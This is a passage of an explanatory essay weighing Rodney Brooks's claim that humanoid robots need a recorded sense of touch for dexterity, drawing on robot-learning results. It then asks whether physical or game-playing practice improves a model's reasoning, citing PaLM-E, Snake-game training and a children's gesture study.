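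Brooks compares touch with three successes of machine learning. Speech recognition systems usually split sound into frequency bands before learning begins, a technique that owes much to telephone engineering. The networks that transformed image recognition kept neighbouring points together and looked for the same patterns all over the picture, a design inspired by the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already divided into tokens. In each case, people had long known how to record the signal and send it to others who could understand it. We have no such tradition for touch, and he thinks it is "probably dumb" to try to teach dexterity without one.

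Brooks supports his argument with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, drops a match and takes about four times as long. Brooks notes that the hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

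The films show that touch makes a person much quicker and surer, but the woman did eventually light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. The task might be harder for a robot that had never felt anything, or the robot might learn to rely on vision in ways that people don't.

The comparison with speech and images is weaker than it looks because newer systems need less of this preparation. Some speech models learn directly from the raw sound wave, and many vision networks just cut a picture into squares and learn the rest. So a machine may be able to learn from touch before people understand how touch works. Someone would still have to collect the data, and that part of Brooks's argument is stronger.

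Brooks acknowledges that some researchers record touch. He praises a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove, with touch sensors in the robot's fingers and palm. A few months earlier, his *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* mentioned gloves that sometimes record the forces people apply. But he considers such data scarce and crude. He also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn which movement to make in response to what they sense now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

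Figure has since moved somewhat closer to his view. In October 2025 it announced a robot with fingertip sensors that it said could detect the weight of a paperclip. The sensors suggest that the company no longer considers video sufficient, though they aren't evidence that the robot's hands are more capable.

Other results suggest that robots can do more without touch than readers of Brooks's essay might expect. He had pointed to his colleague Benjie Holson's proposed "robot Olympics" of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do. That December, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of difficult challenge tasks by training its latest model further on them. Four months later, π0.7 could make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt the right way out without that extra training, using only cameras and joint positions.

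But those robots had two-fingered grippers, and the tasks were in the training data. Brooks's prediction is about humanoids with hands that can do anything ours can, and DeepMind's results with a five-fingered hand fit that prediction better. Unscrewing a bulb doesn't require much precision, but screwing one in requires keeping it straight while turning it, and a person would feel the thread catch. Researchers would need to train the same hand with and without its touch signals to find out whether touch explains the difference.

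If Brooks is right, a machine would need a body with a good sense of touch to work as well as people do in a kitchen, but it wouldn't need living skin or a metabolism. He doesn't think it would need to look human either, and he expects the humanoids of 15 years from now to look like neither today's robots nor people.

### Does physical practice improve other reasoning?

A robot needs to learn about movement to cook. The embodiment view is the stronger claim that physical experience is also the basis of flexible thought about things like contracts and prime numbers. If so, training a model on physical action should make it better at tasks that involve no action.

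A good test of whether controlling a robot improves a model's reasoning about other things would give two identical models equal amounts of further training. One would control a robot and see the results of its actions, while the other would only watch recordings of those actions. Both would then take the same tests of reasoning about unfamiliar, non-physical problems. A third copy, trained on more text, would show whether any improvement came just from extra training. Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 controls robots, but not whether controlling them made it reason better about anything else.

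In 2023 Danny Driess and colleagues at Google built PaLM-E by training language models further on a mixture of pictures, text and robot tasks, then compared each one with the model it had started from. The smallest lost about 87 per cent of its performance on tests of generating language, while the largest lost about 4 per cent. This is evidence that a large enough model can learn robot tasks without losing much of its language ability, but there is no sign that the robot training improved that ability. Less than a tenth of the mixture came from robots, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the effect of physical practice.

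Training on ordinary pictures and text did improve the robots' performance, and π0.7 also depends on knowledge from the web. So far, these machines have mostly reversed the order of human development, in which children handle objects for years before they read about them.

Some evidence suggests that acting helps even when it isn't physical. In 2025 Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained a model with seven billion adjustable numbers to play simple games, including Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake towards food. The model then did better on mathematics questions with pictures, although the training had included no mathematics. Like Lampinen's experiment with the purple horse, this suggests that a loop of acting and seeing the results can improve more general abilities. The snake was only a few squares on a grid, so the benefit didn't depend on a physical body.

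An experiment with children gives similar evidence. In 2014 Miriam Novack and colleagues taught 90 schoolchildren to solve problems such as 4 + 2 + 6 = ? + 6. Some moved magnetic numbers on a board, and others only gestured towards the numbers. Both groups learned to solve the problems they had practised, but the children who gestured were better at applying the method to new kinds of problem. Handling the numbers may have tied the lesson too closely to those particular objects. All the children had already used their hands for years, so the experiment can't show what they would have learned if they had never handled anything.
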